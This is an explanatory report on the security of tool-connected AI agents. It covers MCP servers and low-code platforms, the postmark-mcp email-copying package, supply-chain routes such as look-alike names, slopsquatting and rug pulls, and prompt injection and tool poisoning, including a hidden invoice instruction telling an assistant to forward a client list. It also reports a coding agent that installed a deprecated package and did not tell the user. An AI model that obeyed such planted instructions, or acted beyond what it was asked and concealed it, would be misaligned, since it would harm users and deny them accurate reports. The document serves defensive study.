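# Security risks of tool-connected AI agents: malicious MCP servers and vulnerable low-code AI platforms

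## How AI agents connect to email, databases and other systems

An AI agent is a language model that takes actions by calling software tools, often in several steps without a person approving each one. The model itself only produces text. To send an email or look up a customer, a surrounding program must turn that text into a request to another system, which acts only if the request carries a valid password, key or login. Many of agents' security problems start in this surrounding program, because anyone who writes it or breaks into it can use the credentials it holds.

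Much of this connecting software follows the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets AI applications find and call outside tools. Many organisations also build agents on low-code AI platforms such as Langflow, Flowise and n8n, where staff assemble workflows by joining components on a screen and write little code.

### Where MCP came from

Without a common standard, developers have to write a separate connector for every pairing of an AI application with a data source. Ten applications and 20 sources could need 200 connectors. Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues (2025) call this the "M × N integration problem" in *Systematization of Knowledge*, a survey of MCP's security. If every application and source supports the same standard, 30 pieces of software are enough.

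MCP began in the summer of 2024, when David Soria Parra pitched the idea to Justin Spahr-Summers (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, *Two Years of MCP Builders*, 2026). They built it at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and the company released it on 25 November 2024. Anthropic's announcement, *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024), came with ready-made connectors for systems including Google Drive, Slack, GitHub and the Postgres database. In December 2025 the project moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, a vendor-independent body under the non-profit Linux Foundation.

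Soria Parra and Delimarsky put monthly downloads of MCP's developer kits at more than 90 million in November 2025 and more than 700 million a year later. Downloads overstate the number of users, since automated build systems fetch the same kit repeatedly, but a rise that large is hard to explain without real growth in use. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026) reports that MCP tool calls from ChatGPT users in August 2026 were 98 times January's level, though that multiple depends heavily on how low January's level was.

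### One request, from the user to the mail service

Suppose an accountant types "email this invoice to the customer" into a chat assistant that has an email tool. The assistant is the MCP host, the AI application that connects to MCP servers. An MCP server is a program that provides tools to an AI application over MCP. For each server, the host runs a small component called a client, which manages the connection to that server.

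Before the accountant types anything, the host asks the email server which tools it offers, and the server returns a list. For each tool, the list gives a name, the fields to fill in (here the recipient, subject, body and attachment) and a tool description, the text the model uses to learn what the tool does and how to call it. The server's developer writes this description, and the model relies on it when choosing a tool.

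When the accountant presses Enter, the host sends the model the sentence, the conversation so far, the invoice and the tool descriptions. With most commercial assistants, the model runs on an AI company's computers, so that company receives all of this. The only login used at this point is the host's login to the AI company. The model does not need the mail password and normally never receives it.

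The model answers with a structured request that contains the name of the email tool, the client's address, a subject line, a short message and the invoice. No email has been sent yet. The model never connects to an outside system directly, as Gaire and colleagues explain. The host receives the request and can check it against its own rules, or show it to the user, before passing it on.

Hosts vary a good deal in how careful they are at this point. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the current specification for tool calls, states that a person should always be able to refuse a call, and that the host should display the inputs first "to avoid malicious or accidental data exfiltration". Exfiltration means copying data out of an organisation without permission. The first revision, Model Context Protocol (2024), used the same wording about refusing calls. In specifications of this kind,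 "must" is binding and "should" allows exceptions, so a host that lets an agent work through fifty invoices overnight after one blanket approval still complies with the standard. Gaire and colleagues describe human approval as the primary defence against harmful tool calls, and often the only one.

Once the host allows the request, the client passes the tool's name and the completed fields to the server. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) includes the design principle that a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers. The email server therefore gets the message and the attachment, but not the accountant's earlier questions about payroll unless the model copies them into one of the fields. The host can enforce that separation but cannot control what the server does with the message afterwards.

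The server now contacts the mail service and identifies itself with an API key, a long secret string that the mail service issued to the accountant's firm. The mail service checks that the key is valid and sends the message. The key is the same whether the accountant, the model or the server's author composed the request, so the mail service cannot determine which of them did.

Finally, the server returns a line of text reporting success, the host adds it to the conversation, and the model tells the accountant that the invoice is on its way. The accountant approved a request to the server and read a report that came from the server, so neither the approval prompt nor the report would show if the server had also sent a copy of the invoice to a stranger.

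### Local and remote servers

The email server in this story could be running in either of two places, and the choice changes who can see what.

A local server is a program on the user's own machine. The host launches it, and the two exchange messages over the standard channels that programs use to pass text to each other, as Model Context Protocol's *stdio* (2026) describes. The server takes its credentials from the environment, meaning the settings it receives when it starts, according to the glossary of MCP terms published by Zuplo, a vendor of API software. In practice the accountant, or someone in IT, often pastes the mail service's API key into a configuration file and forgets about it. The server runs under the accountant's user account, so unless something restricts it, it can also open the accountant's documents and any other keys on the disk. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best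 Practices* advises hosts to warn users that servers run with the same privileges as the client, and to launch servers in a sandbox, a confined space with limited access to files and the network. Again, hosts may or may not follow this advice.

A remote server runs on somebody else's computer, and the host reaches it over the web. The user typically signs in to the service once and grants the server a token that gives it a defined scope of access. A remote server cannot browse the accountant's disk, but its operator receives everything the model puts into a tool call and can replace the software at any time without the user installing anything. The July 2026 revision of the protocol made every request self-contained and requires each web request to name the tool in its header (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A company's own gateway can therefore log or block particular tools without analysing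 the message itself.

*Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (Sohail, 2026) describes a shift from local to remote servers. In June 2025, Sohail tried to connect to 179 remote servers listed in two public directories. Only 76 accepted a connection, and 65 of those were on Cloudflare's network. The sample is small and skewed, since 150 of the 179 addresses came from Smithery, a commercial directory that also hosts the servers it lists. Still, the results show that a listed server may not accept connections, and that a user's data may pass through the systems of companies the user never chose.

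### Low-code AI platforms

A low-code AI platform is a server, usually shared by a whole team. Staff build workflows in a browser by connecting boxes on a canvas. For example, one box might watch a mailbox, the next pass each new invoice to a language model, a third look up the supplier in a database, and the last send a reply. The platform then runs these steps whenever an invoice arrives.

An invoice may arrive when no one is present to type a password, so the platform has to store a working credential for every system in the workflow: the mailbox, the AI company's service, the database and the outgoing mail. Each new workflow adds more, and after a year a single machine may hold credentials for many of the systems the organisation depends on. Encrypting them on disk is worth doing, but it gives limited protection against an intruder who controls the machine, because the platform must be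 able to decrypt the credentials to use them.

Two ordinary features make the machine running a low-code platform more exposed. Many workflows start when another online service sends the platform a web request, which gives operators a reason to make it reachable from the internet. These platforms also commonly let users add their own code for tasks that the built-in components don't cover, so they run code typed into a web page as part of normal operation.

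Workflows on these platforms can call outside MCP servers, and the platform can itself act as an MCP server, offering a finished workflow as a tool that an outside chat assistant can call. Langflow and n8n each support both. If the accountant's assistant calls a published tool named "send monthly invoices", the platform runs the whole workflow with its own stored keys to the database and the mailbox, even if the accountant has no login to that database.

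### Whose permissions a tool uses

In all of these arrangements, a tool runs with the permissions of the program or account behind it, regardless of why the model called it. A local server can do what the user's account can do. A mail tool can do whatever its API key allows, which may include reading old messages as well as sending new ones. A workflow can do whatever the platform's stored keys allow.

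A developer might tell an agent to read the customer database and never change it. If the login behind the tool can delete records, that instruction doesn't prevent a deletion, because the database will carry out any deletion sent with that login. A read-only login would prevent it. Giving a program only the access its task needs is called least privilege, and it works even when the model goes wrong because the database enforces the limit. *Security Best Practices* describes the opposite approach, in which a server advertises every permission it supports, the client requests them all at the outset, and the resulting token covers all files, all databases and administrative functions. Anyone who steals that token can reach systems unrelated to the original task.

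AI assistants on a developer's machine normally run under the developer's own account, so they can reach whatever the developer can reach. According to the *2026 Global Threat Report* (2026) by the security company CrowdStrike, an unidentified attacker tried to exploit such assistants in August 2025. The attacker uploaded malicious packages of Nx, a software build tool, to npm, the public registry from which JavaScript developers install software. The packages contained code designed to use AI assistants already on the victim's machine to generate commands for stealing login credentials and cryptocurrency. CrowdStrike responded at more than 90 customers whose systems were running the malicious code. In a shorter summary, CrowdStrike (2026) writes that attackers exploited AI tools at more than 90 organisations. If that is the same count, it is overstated, because running the package does not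 prove that an assistant on that machine carried out the commands.

### Prompt injection

An attacker can sometimes hijack an AI agent without getting any software onto the victim's machine, by planting instructions in text that the model reads. This is called prompt injection. It works because the model receives the user's request, the tool descriptions, documents such as invoices, and the results of earlier calls as one body of text, and has no fully reliable way to tell the user's instructions from the attacker's.

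A supplier's invoice might contain an instruction, in white text on a white page, for any AI assistant to forward the firm's client list to an outside address. The accountant doesn't notice it, but the model reads it. If the model complies, the host issues an ordinary tool call and the server uses the firm's genuine key. Sohail credits Greshake and colleagues with this indirect form of the attack, in which the attacker only has to control something the assistant will read.

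CrowdStrike had seen only limited use of prompt injection by real attackers by the end of 2025. Its analysts cite one reported case, in which a phishing email carried hidden text meant to confuse an AI system that sorted incoming mail, and they judge that such methods did not yet work consistently at scale. This is one company's view of one year, and a successful injection can be hard to spot afterwards because the logs record a valid call with a valid key.

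### CVE, CVSS and the KEV catalog

Attackers can also exploit ordinary programming errors, which security staff track with public systems. A CVE number is a unique identifier for one software flaw, such as CVE-2025-3248 in Langflow. A CVSS score rates a flaw's severity from 0 to 10, and scores of 9 and above count as critical. Flaws that allow remote code execution, meaning an attacker can run their own code on someone else's machine over a network, often score 9 or above when the attacker needs no login.

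The score measures how bad a flaw could be, not whether anyone has exploited it. To check for exploitation, defenders use the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog, maintained by the US cybersecurity agency CISA. A flaw's presence in the catalog is strong evidence of real attacks, but its absence is weaker evidence of safety because CISA can list only exploitation that somebody noticed.

All of these systems deal with mistakes in software. A program written to steal data is working as intended, so a scanner that compares installed software with the CVE list can easily miss it.

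### A fake email server and a Langflow flaw

CrowdStrike's review of 2025 describes attacks involving a malicious MCP server and a vulnerable low-code AI platform. In the third quarter, someone published postmark-mcp, which imitated the email company Postmark's own MCP server and forwarded users' emails to an address the attacker controlled. From April onwards, many attackers exploited CVE-2025-3248, a vulnerability in Langflow, to keep access to Langflow servers, steal credentials and install malware, including ransomware.

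The victims of postmark-mcp installed the attacker's program themselves and gave it a working mail key, whereas Langflow's users installed genuine software and outside attackers exploited a flaw in it. CrowdStrike attributes the ransomware to operators of a strain called Cerber, who distributed "hundreds of ransom notes". The number of victims is hard to estimate from that figure, because ransomware commonly leaves a note in every folder it encrypts, and a few badly hit machines could account for all the notes.

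## The postmark-mcp server that copied outgoing email

Companies use Postmark, part of the software firm ActiveCampaign, to send automated email such as receipts and password resets. In June 2025 its developers put an experimental MCP server on GitHub. Postmark's *Teaching AI to speak email with our new MCP server* describes four tools, for sending an ordinary email, filling in and sending a template, listing the templates and fetching delivery statistics. To use it, a developer had to copy the code from GitHub, enter a Postmark API key and connect an AI assistant to the server.

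Hardly anyone seems to have done so. Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source projects, recorded one star (a GitHub bookmark) and two forks (copies that other users make to work on) for the project that summer.

Postmark had not put its server on npm, so the name postmark-mcp was free. Semgrep's *So the first malicious MCP server has been found on npm* (2025) explains that anyone with an npm account can publish under a free name with a single command. In September someone copied Postmark's code and published it as postmark-mcp. The copy listed as its author the Postmark employee who, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails*, had created the genuine server. A developer who looked up that name would have found a real person at the right company.

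This was a supply-chain attack, meaning one that reaches victims through software they install from someone else.

### Fifteen clean versions in two days

*Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* (2025), a post by Snyk, which sells code-scanning tools, gives the fullest set of dates. The publisher released version 1.0.0 on 15 September and, after a rapid series of small updates, version 1.0.18 on 17 September. The first malicious version, 1.0.16, also came out on 17 September, according to the security news site The Hacker News. The security company Koi published its discovery of the malicious change on 25 September, by which time the package had disappeared from npm. Koi counts fifteen clean versions, though 1.0.0 to 1.0.15 would make sixteen if the publisher skipped no numbers.

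The package was therefore harmless for about two days, and then copied email for about eight days before the public warning. Techzine's *Malware in MCP server reveals fundamental security problem* instead reported that the backdoor had forwarded email "for months". That claim probably comes from Koi's post, which warns that a tool can behave properly for months before turning malicious, and describes a hypothetical company noticing the theft months late. Neither could have happened in this case.

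*Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) describes the incident as a rug pull, a change that makes a tool malicious after users have come to trust it. The package had only two days to earn that trust, so most of it came from Postmark's name and the publisher's account. Koi traced the account to a software engineer in Paris with a real name and an active GitHub profile. The same account had published 31 other packages, so a user who checked the publisher would have found a track record, though not for this tool.

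npm does not let publishers overwrite a version they have already released, a rule recorded in its 2014 post on download counts, *numeric precision matters*. The attacker therefore had to release the malicious code under a new version number. Anyone who stayed on 1.0.15 kept a clean copy, while assistants set to fetch the latest version picked up the malicious one automatically.

### What the added line did

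If the accountant emailing an invoice had installed postmark-mcp, the model would have received a tool with fields for the recipient, subject and text, and optional fields such as a sender and links to attachments. The tool had no field for blind copies, so an approval prompt would have shown nothing wrong.

The line added to the server's code then put an outside address in the blind-copy field of the request to Postmark, so Postmark also delivered the invoice to that address. In the code that Snyk published from version 1.0.18, the server then reports success to the host with the message's ID, recipient and subject, using the same wording as the genuine server's documentation. The program's own log also recorded the recipient and subject but not the extra address.

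The line that blind-copied the email was ordinary program code, and no hidden instruction reached the model. The Stack's *Postmark MCP dupe was quietly sending emails to a third-party* mistakenly described the line as telling agents to blind-copy their email. The difference matters for defence because a model with perfect resistance to prompt injection would have sent the same copies.

In the code Snyk published for version 1.0.18, the added line that copies emails appears only in the tool for ordinary emails, not in the tool for templates. Most accounts, including Koi's, nevertheless state that the server copied every email. The server also did not copy messages that a company's website or billing system sent directly through Postmark, because those never passed through it. Infosecurity Magazine incorrectly reported that the line gave the server access to all emails and the power to reset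 passwords, though a copied email containing a password-reset link could have let the attacker into somebody's account.

The theft could have been worse. The server needed the customer's Postmark key to work, and Postmark's *Messages API* shows that anyone with such a key can also look up messages already sent, including their text. The published code does not use the key that way or send it to the attacker, but a few more lines would have been enough to do so.

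### Why mail controls were likely to miss it

Email security tools often test whether a message really comes from the domain it names. Two common checks are SPF, which tests whether the domain's owner has authorised the sending computer, and DKIM, which verifies a digital signature. PowerDMARC, which sells email authentication services, points out that the stolen copies would have passed both because they were sent normally through the customer's legitimate provider. The person who received the invoice could not have noticed the copying either, because messages that Postmark delivers never include the blind-copy list, according to its *Changes to the way we handle headers when sending with SMTP*.

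Tools that check a company's outgoing email for confidential data usually run on its own mail system. The MCP server sent messages directly to Postmark over the web, so they probably bypassed those tools. Network monitoring would have shown a developer's machine contacting Postmark, as expected for a machine running a Postmark tool. Snyk advised blocking the attacker's domain at the network boundary, but this would have done little to stop the copies because Postmark's servers delivered them.

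The copies left traces in the customer's Postmark account. Postmark's record of each sent message includes its blind-copied recipients, and customers can also look up every recipient in an activity view. Postmark's *How does Monthly Pricing work?* explains that each blind-copied address counts as one email, so the copies would also have raised the customer's monthly count. A firm whose assistant sent 200 emails, each to one recipient, would have used 400 emails of its allowance.

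Companies had to check their message history fairly soon, though, because Postmark keeps it for 45 days unless the customer pays for longer. The first copies, from 17 September, would have disappeared from a standard account at the start of November. A company that heard about the incident in December could still have seen that its sending volume had jumped in the autumn, but it could not have listed the earliest leaked messages.

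### How many emails, and whose

The most widely repeated numbers come from a short calculation in Koi's post.

| Step | Figure | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly downloads | 1,500 | npm's download counter |
| Share in active use | 20% | Koi's assumption |
| Organisations affected | about 300 | 20% of 1,500 |
| Emails per organisation per day | 10 to 50 | Koi's assumption |
| Emails copied per day | 3,000 to 15,000 | 300 × 10, and 300 × 50 |

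Koi admits to guessing, and only the first row is based on a measurement. Even that figure, 1,500 downloads a week, does not show steady use. The Hacker News reports 1,643 downloads over the package's whole life, which lasted ten days at most, so the weekly figure and the total count largely the same downloads. Infosecurity Magazine misreported the figure as 15,000 users but kept Koi's 300 organisations, although 20% of 15,000 is 3,000.

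Downloads also overstate users here, as they do for MCP's developer kits. npm's count includes downloads by build systems, by robots that fetch every package for analysis, and by mirrors, which are outside servers that keep copies of the registry. A mirror fetches each new version once, usually on the day it appears. The publisher of postmark-mcp released up to nineteen versions in three days, so its 1,643 downloads average roughly 86 per version. Mirrors and robots could account for a good part of those. npm's explanation of its count dates from 2014, and automated scanning has probably grown since.

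When the program starts, it looks for a Postmark key, tests the key against Postmark, and shuts down if either step fails. Only Postmark customers who had connected it to their accounts and ran version 1.0.16 or later could therefore have had email copied.

The download count can also be too low. npm doesn't count installations from a copy already stored on the user's machine, and a company with its own internal mirror might download a package once and distribute it to fifty developers. More than 1,643 people could therefore have run the package, but it is still hard to derive an estimate of 300 organisations from that figure. If ten Postmark customers had connected it, each sending 10 to 50 emails a day through an assistant, the attacker would have received 100 to 500 emails a day, and nothing in the public evidence makes ten customers less likely than 300.

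The number may have been low. Dave Ferguson of the software security company ReversingLabs thought the attack "may have been just a test", since the genuine project on GitHub had one watcher and two stars. The fake was easier to install than the original, so it may have had more users, but both drew on the same small group of Postmark customers who wanted an AI assistant to send their mail in September 2025.

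Koi also has a commercial interest in a large estimate, because its post ends by recommending its own product, which screens packages before developers can install them. Its account of how the copying worked has independent support, since Snyk published the code and Postmark confirmed that the package was stealing email, but its estimate of the scale does not. No organisation appears to have said publicly that postmark-mcp copied its messages, so the number of victims could be in the hundreds, or close to zero.

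### Who published it

At first it was unclear whether Postmark itself had been breached. Snyk could not say whether the attack had affected the official GitHub repository, which it noted had gone offline at about the time of its post. Postmark then denied any part in the package, and said that it had not published its MCP server on npm before the incident and that its mail service remained secure. This account fits Koi's comparison, which showed that the attacker had taken Postmark's public code and added the malicious line.

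Koi treats the engineer in Paris as the culprit and speculates about money trouble or a bribe. An advisory from the security firm NopalCyber, *Malicious postmark-mcp npm Package Allows Email Exfiltration via MCP Ecosystem* (2025), instead states that someone had compromised his npm account, but gives no evidence for this. It also describes a single attacker-controlled account as the publisher of all the releases, including the clean ones, and reports that the author of the package deleted it.

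The registry record fits a dishonest publisher better than a hijacked account. The same account uploaded the first clean version on 15 September and deleted the package after Koi got in touch. A hijacker would have had to control the account throughout, without its owner noticing or objecting even after the security press covered the story. Koi also said the domain receiving the stolen mail "might" be another of the engineer's side projects. The engineer did not reply to Koi or Infosecurity Magazine, and he seems to have published no explanation since.

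This evidence doesn't prove who published the malicious code. The registry records only which account published a file, and someone who had taken over the engineer's npm account might also have controlled his website. The motive is just as uncertain. Semgrep suggested that the attacker might have wanted one particular user's emails, but doubted that anyone would ever find out.

### Why deleting the package did not end the copying

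Koi reported the package to npm and wrote to the publisher, who deleted it without replying. Deletion prevented new installations from the registry but did not remove the package from machines that already had it. A host launches a local MCP server from the copy on the user's disk, without needing to check that the package is still on npm, so an installed copy could still add the outside address to each email the assistant sent.

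Koi overstated this too when it wrote that all 1,500 weekly downloads remained compromised. Some were clean versions and many were probably not installations, but the basic warning was right. Other copies may also have survived on mirrors. In 2014, npm explained that dozens of servers outside its control copy a package as soon as someone publishes it.

To stop the copying, each user therefore had to remove the program and its entry in the AI application's settings. Snyk also advised replacing the Postmark key and any password or access link in the copied emails, and searching the mail logs for the outside address.

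Automated warnings arrived late. OSV, an open database of software flaws and malicious packages, published *MAL-2025-47604* (2025) on 26 September, marking the package as malicious from version 1.0.16. Snyk published *Malicious Package Affecting postmark-mcp package* (2025) the same day. It notes that the package has no CVE number, so scanners that check only the CVE list would still have missed it.

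Postmark has since published the genuine server on npm under ActiveCampaign's prefix. Only accounts that ActiveCampaign authorises can publish under that prefix, so an outsider can imitate the rest of the package's name but not the prefix that identifies its owner.

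## How malicious MCP servers get installed and updated

Installing a local MCP server usually means pasting a few lines into the AI application's settings. These lines contain a command that the application runs when it starts, often using a package runner, which downloads a package and launches it in one step. npx does this for packages on npm, and uvx for packages on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The runner also downloads every other package the server depends on. The developer may never look at any of this code, and the runner may download some of it again weeks later.

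An attacker can interfere with installation at several points. The developer might enter the wrong package name, copy the command from a bad tutorial, or find the server in a directory that doesn't vet its listings. One of the server's dependencies might become malicious. If an AI agent does the installing, it may choose the package itself, and the developer may never read the name.

### A survey of 127 installation guides

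In *Breaking the Protocol*, Maloyan and Namiot (2026) surveyed 127 guides to installing MCP servers and identified four ways a malicious server could reach a user.

| Route | Share | How the server arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Look-alike names | 34% | An attacker registers a near-copy of a known package name |
| Compromised dependencies | 28% | An attacker tampers with a package that a genuine server relies on |
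| Misleading tutorials | 23% | A guide sends readers to a malicious repository |
| Marketplaces | 15% | An extension marketplace for code editors lists a malicious server after little vetting |

They also found that 73% of the guides, about 93 of the 127, tell readers to run code straight from a GitHub address without an integrity check. Such a check compares the downloaded files with a fingerprint of a version someone has already examined. Without it, the reader runs whatever the repository contains that day.

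The finding about the 93 guides is more useful than the shares in the table, which are not based on counts of infections. Maloyan and Namiot explain neither how they chose the guides nor how they arrived at a percentage for each route. An installation guide cannot show how many people later mistyped a package name. The shares are also hard to reconcile, because a reader who runs code from a GitHub address bypasses the registries, where look-alike names are supposedly the biggest danger. Attackers have used most of these routes, but there is little evidence for the ranking.

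### Look-alike names and tampered packages

Maloyan and Namiot give the example of a file-handling server whose name is missing one letter of "filesystem". npm keeps outsiders from publishing under ActiveCampaign's prefix, so their claim that the package registries do not protect names is too strong for npm, but a prefix only helps users who know which one to expect.

AI agents that find and install their own tools can install a lookalike package by mistake, as a hurried developer might. *Package Security Problems for AI Agents* (2026) describes an agent choosing a package whose name differs by one character from a popular one and treating it as genuine. Language models also sometimes invent package names when they write code. An attacker who notices an invented name can register it and wait for a model to suggest it again. This is called slopsquatting. The name postmark-mcp was available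 until the attacker took it, and a model asked for Postmark's server could easily have guessed it.

Malware can install an MCP server that the victim never chose. In February 2026, the security company Socket described malicious npm packages whose names resembled those of popular packages, such as the coding assistant claude-code and the small utility supports-color. *SANDWORM_MODE* (Raj, 2026) explains that the packages stole credentials, set up a malicious MCP server on the victim's machine, and registered it in coding assistants such as Cursor. A company that reviews the MCP servers its staff request would not have reviewed this one, because nobody requested it.

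Attackers can also compromise a genuine MCP server through its dependencies, without using a look-alike name. A server may rely on dozens of packages, and an attacker who takes over one maintainer's account can publish a malicious version to everyone downstream. The software company Island found that 84% of MCP packages with a known number of maintainers had only one, according to SecurityBrief US. For many packages, one stolen login may therefore be enough to publish a malicious version. In June 2026, a variant of Shai-Hulud, malware that spreads from package to package, hit MCP-themed packages on PyPI and targeted the keys of AI coding assistants, according to Help Net Security's *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* (2026).

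### Tutorials, marketplaces and proposed changes

Attackers can also make a fake server appear to have a community. *SmartLoader Clones Oura Ring MCP to Deploy Supply Chain Attack* (2026), by the security company Straiker, describes attackers who copied a genuine MCP server that lets AI assistants read sleep and health data from the Oura Ring. Several GitHub accounts then copied the fake server, so the project seemed to have a following. Another account published a version with installation instructions and an added malicious file, and the attackers got it listed on MCP Market, a public directory of servers.

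The source code on GitHub matched the original, but the release archive that users downloaded contained an extra file. That file led to the installation of StealC, a program that steals saved passwords, login cookies and cryptocurrency wallets. A developer who read the code on GitHub before downloading the archive would still have been infected.

Straiker analyzed the malware itself, and that part of its account is solid. Its claims about the attackers and the campaign's scale are weaker. It says the campaign exposed thousands of developers and end users but gives no count of downloads or infections. It also says the attackers spent months building credibility before deploying the malware, but its own timeline puts the first fake accounts only about one month before the malicious repository. Straiker treats the original author's absence from the contributor list as proof that one operator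 ran all the accounts, but the author would also be missing if the uploader had discarded the project's history.

MCP marketplaces do little to keep malicious servers out. When the software security vendor OX Security submitted a malicious test server to 11 of them, nine accepted it without review. Vetting would also be difficult to do well. *What 17,845 GitHub Repos Taught Us About Malicious MCP Servers* (2025) describes a preliminary automated audit of MCP projects on GitHub that the malware-scanning service VirusTotal ran in June 2025. The audit flagged nearly 8% of them, about 1,400, as possibly malicious. VirusTotal warned that careless developers also publish code with critical flaws, so many of the flagged projects may not be intentionally malicious.

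*Deadbugz* (Fogel, 2026) reports that in August 2026 a single GitHub account sent 23 pull requests (proposed code changes) to unrelated AI and developer projects within 74 minutes. Seventeen of them added a remote MCP server called productivity-suite to a project's settings. Four pointed to a hidden script on the user's own machine, and two tried to get the server listed in directories. If a maintainer had accepted one, developers who later downloaded that project might have received the server with it. When Fogel's company, Pillar Security, reviewed the requests, 19 were closed, four were still open, and none had been merged through GitHub. Fogel reports no victims.

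### Abandoned servers that agents remember

A server can be dangerous even if no one has tampered with it. When a developer tells a coding agent to "set up a GitHub MCP", the agent chooses which package to install. Glow Labs, the research team at Glow Security, documented an agent choosing an old example server from Anthropic over the MCP server that GitHub maintains. The Anthropic server's repository is archived and carries a warning that it will receive no more security updates.

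Help Net Security's *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* describes a Glow Labs study of transcripts from real coding sessions in which an agent installed or suggested a deprecated server, one its developers have told people to stop using. In 98% of those sessions the agent appears to have supplied the name from its training data, and in the other 2% the user asked for the old package. The pattern appeared in several products, including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex CLI, and in models from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI.

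Glow Labs looked only at sessions that had already gone wrong, so the 98% measures where the bad names came from, not how often agents chose them. The figure could still be 98% if agents chose a maintained server 999 times out of 1,000.

Glow Labs found four high-severity flaws in the old example servers. The worst is in the Puppeteer server, which lets an agent control a web browser. A prompt injection can make the agent use that server to start any program on the machine, so an attacker can run commands once the developer has allowed the agent to browse the web. Glow Labs reported the flaw, but the maintainers closed the report because they had archived the server in May 2025. Nobody had seen an attacker use the flaw when Help Net Security published its article. The four flaws have no CVE numbers, so many scanners will miss them.

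Since July 2025, npm has recorded over 17.3 million downloads of the deprecated packages in Glow Labs' count, and five of these packages are in npm's top 100 for MCP. The old GitHub server alone had 185,239 downloads in one week, more than a hundred times as many as postmark-mcp had in total. Download counts overstate the number of users here too, but even a small fraction of that total would mean many machines are running code that no one will fix.

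Removing the packages would be difficult. According to Nadav Claude Cohen, a researcher at Glow, npm does not let an owner withdraw a package that has other owners, that other public packages depend on, or that had 300 or more downloads in the past week. The old GitHub server has six owners. npm does remove malware, but Cohen found no case in which it removed a package for having vulnerabilities. Marking a package as deprecated produces a warning, but that may not help either. In one session, the agent saw on npm that the package was deprecated and installed it anyway without telling the user.

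Cohen thinks AI companies are unlikely to correct the models because updating them is expensive. That may be too pessimistic, since these companies release new models several times a year. But new models will keep learning the old names from old tutorials unless someone filters those tutorials out of the training text. The official prefix, which protects users from imitators, doesn't help here because these packages really do come from the MCP project.

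### Rug pulls and automatic updates

A rug pull works because many users let their servers update automatically, so an attacker who controls a package can reach people who installed it long ago. In the postmark-mcp case, the clean period lasted two days. Koi's *MCP Malware Wave Continues* describes a second case, found within a week of the first, involving mcp-runcommand-server, an npm package that lets an AI assistant run commands on the user's machine. The publisher released a clean version on 6 September 2025 and a malicious one on 30 September, and the package was installed hundreds of times in between.

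The malicious version opened two connections that gave an outsider remote control of the machine. The first opened during installation, so even a developer who installed the package only to examine it was compromised. The second opened each time the server ran. The advertised tool still worked normally.

Koi concludes that the attacker waited nearly a month for trust to build. The motive is less clear in a related case. *3 Malicious MCP servers found on PyPI* (Korolevski, 2025) reports that three Python packages, with 1,600 downloads in total, connected to the same outside address. Their Chinese documentation stated that the program connects to a specified address when it starts. Korolevski suggests that the attacker was hiding in plain sight. The packages could also have been a reckless experiment, though the effect on anyone who installed them would be the same.

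How far a malicious release spreads depends on how the host fetches its servers. Noma Security notes, in research reported in Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution*, that servers set to "latest" fetch new package versions every time the agent loads. If 500 developers use that setting and each opens an assistant every working day, a malicious release published on Monday morning will be running on nearly all 500 machines by the evening, although none of the developers decided to update. If they had all kept a fixed copy, the release would have reached only those who installed or updated the server that day.

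Naming an exact version of an MCP server is safer, but the server's dependencies can often still change. The network security company Corelight found that one of its own servers, fixed at a single release, had run with 15 different sets of dependencies over five weeks, although nobody had changed the settings. The package runner had ignored the project's list of exact dependency versions and looked up the packages again whenever it rebuilt the server. Of the 69 packages, 23 changed, including the one that handles encryption. Corelight then examined 35 MCP servers from its lab and two vendors' catalogues and found that the recommended installation method for 23 of them would fetch dependencies from a public registry at every launch, installation or image build.

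The danger depends on timing, because a hijacked release may stay up for only minutes or hours. Corelight's assistant started one server 162 times in a week, or about once an hour, but most launches reused files already on the machine. The runner rebuilt the server only about once every two days. If rebuilds happen at random times, a malicious dependency that is public for one hour has roughly a 2% chance of reaching a given machine, so it would reach about ten machines out of 500. One that stays public for a week would reach nearly all of them.

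A remote server can carry out a rug pull without the user downloading anything. *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026), an article OX Security contributed to The Hacker News, notes that a remote server may run entirely different code from what is in its public repository. A developer who reviews the repository may therefore not have seen the code the server runs.

An MCP server's operator can also change without any announcement. OX checked 15,465 listings in five directories, with 5,095 distinct host names. About 2.3% of the host names no longer led anywhere, and six were on expired domains that anyone could register for $4 to $12 a year. Anyone who registered one would start receiving requests from any agent still set up to use the old server. OX does not report that anyone has done this.

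Outsiders can rarely check these remote servers for hidden instructions, because most require a login before showing their list of tools. Of the 76 that Sohail could reach in June 2025, 63 required a login and only seven were open to inspection. A scanner found no problems in those seven.

### OX Security's "Plug and Pray" study

In its largest study, OX examined what malicious servers look like. Between July and October 2026 it analysed 542,207 open-source npm packages, PyPI packages, MCP servers and agent skills (instruction files that an agent loads when it needs them). Infosecurity Magazine reports the findings for MCP servers as percentages, without giving the number of MCP servers analysed or the number flagged as suspicious, so 22% of the flagged servers could be a dozen or a thousand.

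| Finding | Share | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection or tool poisoning | 22% | Flagged MCP servers |
| Code that runs during installation or import | 16% | Flagged MCP servers |
| OX could identify a source owner | 70% | MCP servers, possibly only the flagged ones |
| Runs on infrastructure the publisher controls | 67% | MCP servers, possibly only the flagged ones |
| Malicious in the first version OX observed | 82% | Probably flagged MCP servers |

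Tool poisoning means hiding instructions to the model in a tool's description or other details. OX argues that such instructions are now more common than malicious code in some ecosystems. For MCP servers, OX bases this on finding hidden instructions in 22% of flagged servers and malicious code in 16%, but the 16% covers only code that runs when someone installs or loads the program. The malicious line in postmark-mcp ran when the assistant sent an email, so it would fall into neither group. The two groups make up at most 38% of the flagged servers, so at least 62% must have been flagged for some other reason.

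If the 82% figure is right, most malicious servers were malicious from the start, so their attackers did not first earn trust with a clean version. Rug pulls account for at most 18% of malicious servers. The other attackers had to gain trust in another way, such as by using a familiar company name or a GitHub project with a fake following. In those cases, the malicious behavior was already there for a good review to find before installation.

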